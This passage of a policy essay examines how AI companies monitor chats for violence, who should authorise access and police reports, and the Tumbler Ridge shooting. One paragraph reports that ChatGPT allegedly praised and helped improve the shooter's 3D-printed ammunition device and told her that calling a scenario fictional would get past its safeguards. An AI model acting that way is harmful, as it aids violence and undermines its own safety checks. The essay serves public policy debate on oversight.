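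Clio could replace some human reading of individual chats. A developer that wants to know whether its hacking classifier wrongly flags honest programmers can read a description of several hundred flagged conversations without opening any of them. It could keep such descriptions for years after deleting the conversations, with little risk to anyone. But Clio's privacy rule hides very small groups, including a single person planning an attack, which is what a safety team most needs to find. Anthropic's hierarchical summarization solves that problem by keeping summaries linked to accounts, but this removes the main protection that Clio offers.

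Clio still needs the original conversations, so the objection to storing them remains. With Clio, a company could delete them sooner if it ran the analysis every night and kept only the results.

### What consumers get

None of the new designs covers ordinary users. Private Safety Processing is for eligible businesses and API customers, and the settings for ChatGPT's free and individually paid plans have not changed. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's June policy still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers. Anthropic says the policy changed nothing for consumers because the company already stored their conversations. Individual Claude subscribers therefore have less protection than bank employees who use Claude at work, even when they ask about something as private as a biopsy result.

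Part of this difference has a practical reason. The business designs work because the customer and the possible offender are usually different people, whereas a consumer is both. If Anthropic sent its Safety Cases to the user, it would warn only the possible offender, and a user who controlled the storage could delete the evidence. A developer that wants to investigate consumers will therefore need to hold some of the text itself.

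Anthropic could keep consumer chats under stricter terms. It already promises certain businesses that it will automatically delete conversations after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires it to keep them, but it deletes a consumer chat within 30 days only if the user deletes it first. It could store a separate safety copy of each consumer chat for 30 days. After that, it could rely on the version in the user's history, encrypted so that staff could open it only after a flag. The tamper-proof record of each time a reviewer opens a conversation would work for consumers too. Anthropic could use it to tell people that someone had read their chat, after a delay if an investigation was still going on.

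## Who authorizes access, enforcement and reports to the police

A tamper-proof log records that a reviewer opened a conversation only after it has happened, so preventing unjustified access requires someone who can refuse permission beforehand. At an AI company, that person usually works for the company. European judges have decided several cases about who may give such permission when the authorities want someone's data, and have rejected prosecutors, police officers and ministers in that role.

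### What makes an approver independent

An Estonian court convicted a person known as H.K. of several thefts, of using someone else's bank card and of violence against people involved in court proceedings. Some of the evidence came from phone records that police had obtained with the approval of the prosecutor's office. Estonian law required prosecutors to act independently and to look for evidence on both sides. In *H.K. v Prokuratuur* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that these duties were not enough, because the same office directed the investigation and could later argue the case in court. The court said whoever approves access must be separate from the authority that requests it, take no part in the investigation, and be neutral between the state and the suspect.

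The Court applied this rule a year later in the Irish murder case. Irish law let a senior police officer approve requests from other officers, with help from a specialist police unit. The Court ruled this out and added that a judge's review afterwards could not make up for the lack of an independent check beforehand. In cases of real urgency, the authorities may act first, but the independent check must follow within a short time.

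An independent approver also needs the power to refuse. In a case about two stolen phones, an Italian judge asked the Court about a law that seemed to require the judge to grant a prosecutor access to phone records. The Court ruled in 2024 that the judge must be able to refuse if the offence is clearly not serious. The approver needs the facts as well. In *Zakharov*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian judges who authorised wiretaps often could not see the material behind a request, so they had little to check.

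The European Court of Human Rights requires a body outside the executive to approve bulk interception, and it ruled against Britain partly because ministers issued the warrants. Under a 2016 British law, a minister still signs the warrant, but it takes effect only if a senior judge acting as a commissioner approves it. The commissioner has three working days to confirm or cancel an urgent warrant against a particular target.

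The Hadopi ruling requires prior approval for only some steps. The French agency could usually look up the name behind an IP address without approval, because the name alone revealed little. The third time the same person came up, a court or independent body had to approve before the agency could link the person's name to a list of films and music. That link might reveal, for example, the person's politics or sexual orientation. The approval could not be left to software alone.

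A few months later, the Court required the same kind of approval before police search a mobile phone, except in justified emergencies. In that case, Austrian officers had tried to unlock a man's phone after finding 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to him. A chatbot account is more like the contents of a phone than like an IP address.

These rulings bind states, so a developer can lawfully let its own staff decide who reads which conversations, within the limits of the GDPR. But the reason for excluding the Estonian prosecutor applies to companies too. An executive deciding whether to report a user must also weigh lawsuits, press coverage and customers who might leave, and these pressures can favour either reporting or not reporting.

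### Four decisions that could need approval

A developer decides whether to run a monitoring programme, what the classifiers should look for, whether a person may open a conversation, and whether to tell the police. It makes the first decision perhaps once a year, but decides many times an hour whether someone may open a conversation. Four kinds of approver could authorize these decisions.

| Approver | Speed | Volume it can handle | Expertise | Independence |
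|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Days, or hours if a judge is on call | Low | Strong on rights, weak on classifiers | Very high |
| Data protection authority | Weeks to years | Low | Strong on data, weak on violence and weapons | High |
| Outside panel | Hours, if members are on call | Moderate | Can combine psychologists, lawyers and weapons specialists | Depends on who appoints and pays the members |
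| Internal officer | Minutes | High | Knows the product and past cases | Low |

Approval of the monitoring programme is a yearly decision, so speed and volume hardly matter, and whoever makes it should be chosen for independence and expertise. A data protection authority is best suited, since an internal officer would be judging their own employer's product. When a company consults an authority under the GDPR about a high-risk plan, the authority normally has eight weeks to respond and can take six more. A court could hear appeals, and a panel could advise on whether the danger is real.

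A new jailbreak may call for a new classifier within days, sooner than a court or an authority could approve it. The United States handles a similar problem by having its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approve, each year, the rules for choosing certain foreign targets, which the agencies then apply to individuals. A data protection authority could likewise approve the criteria for monitoring, including the list of harms and the kinds of evidence that count, after a panel of specialists had checked for rules so broad that they would flag every virologist. An internal officer could then approve technical updates within that list and record the reasons.

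**Opening a conversation.** In the earlier illustration of 100 million conversations a day, about 1,855 reached a human reviewer after both automated checks. If a judge took ten minutes over each, one company would need 39 full-time judges. An authority or a panel would have the same workload. That leaves an internal officer, who should at least not be the person who wants to read the conversation. Based on Hadopi, the officer could approve access to the flagged exchange, while someone outside the company would have to approve opening months of the user's other chats, unless a life was in danger. This would still mean many requests, and it would slow down reviewers who need context to clear innocent people.

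If a user writes that he has a gun and is on his way to his wife's office, an internal officer must be able to call the police at once, and an outside body can check the decision within a few days, as in Britain. Many cases are less clear, such as when a user describes violence for weeks without naming a victim or a date. An on-call panel could judge such a case within a day and wouldn't need to know the user's name. A data protection authority would be too slow and knows little about predicting violence. A court is better placed to decide what the police may see after the initial report. The company could send them a name, a location and the alarming exchange, and they would then need a judge's permission to see the rest of the account.

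An account ban can stay with the developer, because a successful appeal restores the account. No appeal can undo a visit from armed police.

Existing bodies show how hard it is to combine these qualities. In his *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* (2026), Michael Harvey, British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner, describes himself as an officer of the provincial legislature, which keeps the post at a distance from ministers. But independent regulators can be slow. Canada's federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI in April 2023, and three provincial regulators, including British Columbia's, joined it, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026) gives 6 May 2026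 as the date they published their conclusions. Outside panels are faster, but some decide few cases. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts and relies on money from a trust that Meta funds, publishes only a few dozen decisions in a typical year.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The systems look for misuse, including possible furthering of violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Owen and Hayes, two researchers at McGill University, write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), a memo to Canadian ministers, that the systems flagged her conversations several times and that employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police.

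OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government in a letter that staff had considered both whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not report it because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold. Owen and Hayes add that OpenAI worried about "over-enforcement", such as police turning up unannounced at a young person's door.

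On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 people were injured.

After the police published her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account. Its system for recognising banned users who come back had failed to detect her. OpenAI then reported the second account to the police.

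In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI had revised its criteria some months earlier with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI considers the risk imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

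O'Leary does not say whether anyone re-examined accounts banned under the old criteria. If the revision came before the shooting, as the letter suggests, re-examining recent bans for violence might have led to a report in time. The need for stored conversations in such a review is one of the better arguments for keeping flagged chats after a ban.

The case also shows that independent authorization, as the courts have designed it, does not catch failures to act. Judges in *H.K.* and *Big Brother Watch* wanted someone to stop the authorities from acting without good reason. At OpenAI, nobody asked for permission to act, so an approver would have had nothing to veto. To catch that kind of mistake, an outside panel would have to see serious cases that the company has decided not to report. It could review all the close ones and a sample of the others, with names removed.

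### The lawsuits and the privacy order

More than 30 victims' families and survivors sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). On 21 September 2026 the government of British Columbia filed its own suit there. The province wants damages, which would help pay for a new school, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

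The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," its filing argues, as quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the reviewers did their job but lacked the authority to have their recommendation carried out. An internal officer would then need protection like that of a data protection officer under the GDPR, whom the company may not instruct on how to do the job or dismiss for doing it.

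OpenAI has not accepted the claim that calling the police would have changed the outcome. It has called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. But it asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims and argued that they belong in British Columbia, because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, gun rules and schools. A report is only useful if the police can act on it, and a trial might show what officers already knew and could have done in June 2025.

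OpenAI also refused to give the province the chat logs and asked the California court to keep them sealed. It cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the province nor the police had asked for secrecy. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the logs be released on 8 December but withheld conversations about making explosives and other weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

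The magazine Mother Jones had already obtained some of the conversations. It reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made with a 3D printer, later suggested how to improve it, and told her she could get around its safeguards by calling a shooting scenario fictional. If the logs confirm this, the model's answers were the first failure. Refusing to help would have been a milder measure than calling the police and would not have exposed anyone's conversations.

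A separate dispute concerns what an outside regulator may see. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies, its practices and its applications' interactions with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner's office (OIPC) opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to hand over the information. On 27 October, the office announced in its *Newsroom* that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

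The investigation is mainly about how ChatGPT used personal data in its answers, including whether those answers could have influenced behaviour, rather than about the missing police report. OpenAI may have a good legal argument against the order. Even so, eight months after the shooting, an independent authority with legal powers was still waiting for documents about it, and a voluntary panel could only request such documents.

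### What the law requires and what it permits

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a company that hosts other people's information to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The company must pass on all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which member state is concerned, it reports to the authorities in the country where it is based, to Europol, or to both.

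This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, because it does not require a likely crime to be imminent. But Article 18 covers only hosting services, and it is still unclear whether ordinary chats with ChatGPT count as hosting.

A company's duty to report under Article 18 begins when it becomes aware of a possible crime. The article does not require the company to look for crimes, and the act's preamble warns that it provides no legal basis for profiling users to find them. A classifier's score is probably too weak to establish awareness, but a reviewer's reading of the conversation clearly does. A company could therefore avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers, an incentive that conflicts with the law's safety purpose.

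American law usually lets companies report users to the police but seldom requires it. Companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but they have no general federal duty to report a planned shooting. The Stored Communications Act bars many communications companies from disclosing what their users write. It makes an exception when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception lets the company tell a "governmental entity", which the act defines as an American one. A company that wants to warn the RCMP about a Canadian user might have to go through the FBI or find another legal route.

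Corley's order complicates this, because she found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other judges go further and hold that it doesn't apply, OpenAI wouldn't need an exception in the act to report a user, in Canada or anywhere else. Users would also lose the protection of one of the few American laws that could stop a chatbot company from voluntarily handing over their conversations.

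Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal data without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then notify the person concerned in writing without delay. The law would therefore have allowed OpenAI to make a report in June 2025 if it had judged the danger to be an emergency.

### The case for reporting more

A developer sees only what a user types. The police may know that officers have already been called to the house, that there are guns in it or that a school has complained. A conversation that looks ambiguous to staff in San Francisco may, combined with such facts, reveal a threat to an officer in northern British Columbia. A company that waits until the chat itself shows a target, a weapon and a date is relying on one source to establish a threat that several could establish together. OpenAI has accepted part of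 this argument in its new criteria.

Supporters of a legal duty can also cite the one that therapists have. In 1969 a student told a therapist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained him and let him go. Nobody warned her, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Supporters can argue that if therapists may have to break confidentiality, so may a company that has no professional duty of secrecy.

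A legal duty would also stop a company from weighing a stranger's life against its reputation. According to the province, OpenAI's leaders could overrule their own reviewers because no rule prevented it.

### The case against turning companies into informers

Most people who write about violence never commit any. Suppose that in one year a developer's reviewers confirm that 10,000 users have written about hurting somebody, and that ten of those users would go on to attack someone. The company would report 100 users to the police under a strict threshold, including three of the ten, and 5,000 under a loose one, including nine of the ten.

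The loose threshold gives the police a chance to stop six more attacks, but it also sends them to 4,894 more people who would have hurt nobody, or about 816 for each additional attacker. These numbers are invented, and only developers and police forces together could supply real ones.

Whether 816 is too many depends on how the police respond. If a nurse and a plainclothes officer visit each person and offer help, many people would accept 816 such visits to prevent a school shooting. If armed officers break down doors, some of the visits may end in a death. A developer usually cannot control the response, which varies between countries and even between towns. The man who wrote that he sometimes wished his father would die might be glad of a nurse's visit, but he would probably never confide in a chatbot again.

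That last effect could also lead to deaths. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted rules based on the Tarasoff case, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Dangerous patients may have stopped talking, or therapists may have stopped treating them. The estimate may partly reflect other changes in those states, and chatbots don't treat patients, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for AI companies. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces violence.

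Liability also gives companies a reason to report users to the police. After Tumbler Ridge, a company knows that families may sue if it doesn't report. Someone whom police question for an hour and then leave alone is much less likely to sue. A company that fears only lawsuits over failing to report will report whenever it is in doubt, and the police will have to sort through the reports.

Owen and Hayes reject a law built mainly around reporting. They argue it would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits badly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and would act only when harm was already close. They would rather have a regulator examine how companies design their chatbots, assess risks and set thresholds. They call OpenAI's worry about over-enforcement "not entirely unreasonable", but think the decision "cannot be a company's unilateral call".

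Critics are right that the company should not set the threshold for reporting to the police. But a regulator that examines chatbot design still has to tell reviewers what to do when they find a frightening conversation. A narrow duty to report could answer much of the critics' objection. It would apply only after a person had read the conversation and found a credible risk of death or serious injury, and companies would have no duty to search for such conversations. Companies would be penalised for ignoring their own reviewers or having no working procedure, but reviewers would not be penalised for a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong.

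### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the bill would also regulate chatbots and create an independent regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Chatbot companies would have a duty to act responsibly and need crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

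The commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about content suggesting that someone will commit certain acts, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*. The commission would therefore influence the criteria while companies still judged individual cases, which is sensible because some cases move quickly. In *Bill C-34 at a glance*, the law firm Osler appears to read the bill as creating no duty to search for harmful content, though later regulations could require tools that block uploads of child abuse images.

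Critics fear that companies will monitor more anyway. An article in the Epoch Times objects that the bill would make chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police, with unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. A company facing a fine that large may treat guidelines as orders, even though they are less binding than a statutory duty. Canadian judges might then have to decide whether the company was searching on the government's behalf. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effect on Charter rights, says that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

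British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Even if Parliament passes the bill soon, setting up the regulator will probably take 18 months, so OpenAI and its competitors will keep setting their own thresholds until at least 2028.

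### After the decision

Outsiders cannot approve most decisions in advance, so a lot depends on the safeguards that apply afterwards. Developers offer some of the usual ones, but most of these are weak.

| Safeguard | What developers offer now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | OpenAI "may notify" users it has penalised | A firm promise, and notice that someone has read or reported a chat |
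| Reasons | OpenAI's notice may include details and reasons | The conversation, the rule and the part software played |
| Appeal | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept appeals | A decision by someone outside the company |
| Access logs | Anthropic keeps tamper-proof logs for certain organisations | The same for consumers, and an outsider who checks them |
| Outside audit | Little that the public can see | An auditor with access to cases, and a published report |
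| Public statistics | Numbers of bans and of child abuse reports | Comparable figures on violence referrals and mistakes |

Notice is the most useful of these to an individual, because people can't appeal against something they don't know about. But a user who learns of a police report may destroy evidence or act sooner. The EU's Court of Justice therefore requires the authorities to inform people once doing so can no longer endanger an investigation. A developer could likewise agree with the police on a date after which it would tell the user what it had sent. If a human review led to no action, the developer could notify the user within weeks.

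OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service and says it will reverse a penalty if the appeal succeeds. It warns that it may act against people who misuse the process, for example by sending plainly unfounded notices. The warning is understandable for a company with so many users, but it may make someone who lost an account to a classifier's mistake hesitate to appeal.

The Digital Services Act would give users more protection if it covered them. Hosting services must give a penalised user a statement of reasons, including whether they used automated tools. Online platforms must also handle complaints free of charge, not decide them by software alone, and cooperate with certified outside dispute-settlement bodies. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not by itself give these rights to someone banned for a private conversation. It does require OpenAI to pay for a yearly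 independent audit of whether the company meets its duties under the act. Users will benefit from that audit only to the extent that the act applies to ordinary chat.

Access logs deter snooping if somebody reads them. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner reported 71 cases of snooping by 36 healthcare workers after an attack on a Vancouver street festival. The workers had professional duties of confidentiality but still opened records they had no reason to see. A chatbot company's reviewers could be similarly tempted when one of its users is in the news. An outside auditor could check each account access against the reason the reviewer gave, starting with the accounts of well-known people.

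Statistics would help with the threshold for reporting to the police. OpenAI's published count of reports to NCMEC covers only child sexual exploitation, where a report often rests on an illegal image rather than a guess about what someone will do. O'Leary promised to work with Canada on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". Useful figures would include how many conversations reviewers opened, how many cases they recommended for referral, how often managers overruled them, and how many reports went to the police in each country. The public would also need to know how many reports led officers to someone with a real plan and how many to a frightened person without one. Police forces would have to supply those figures, since developers seldom learn the outcome of a report.
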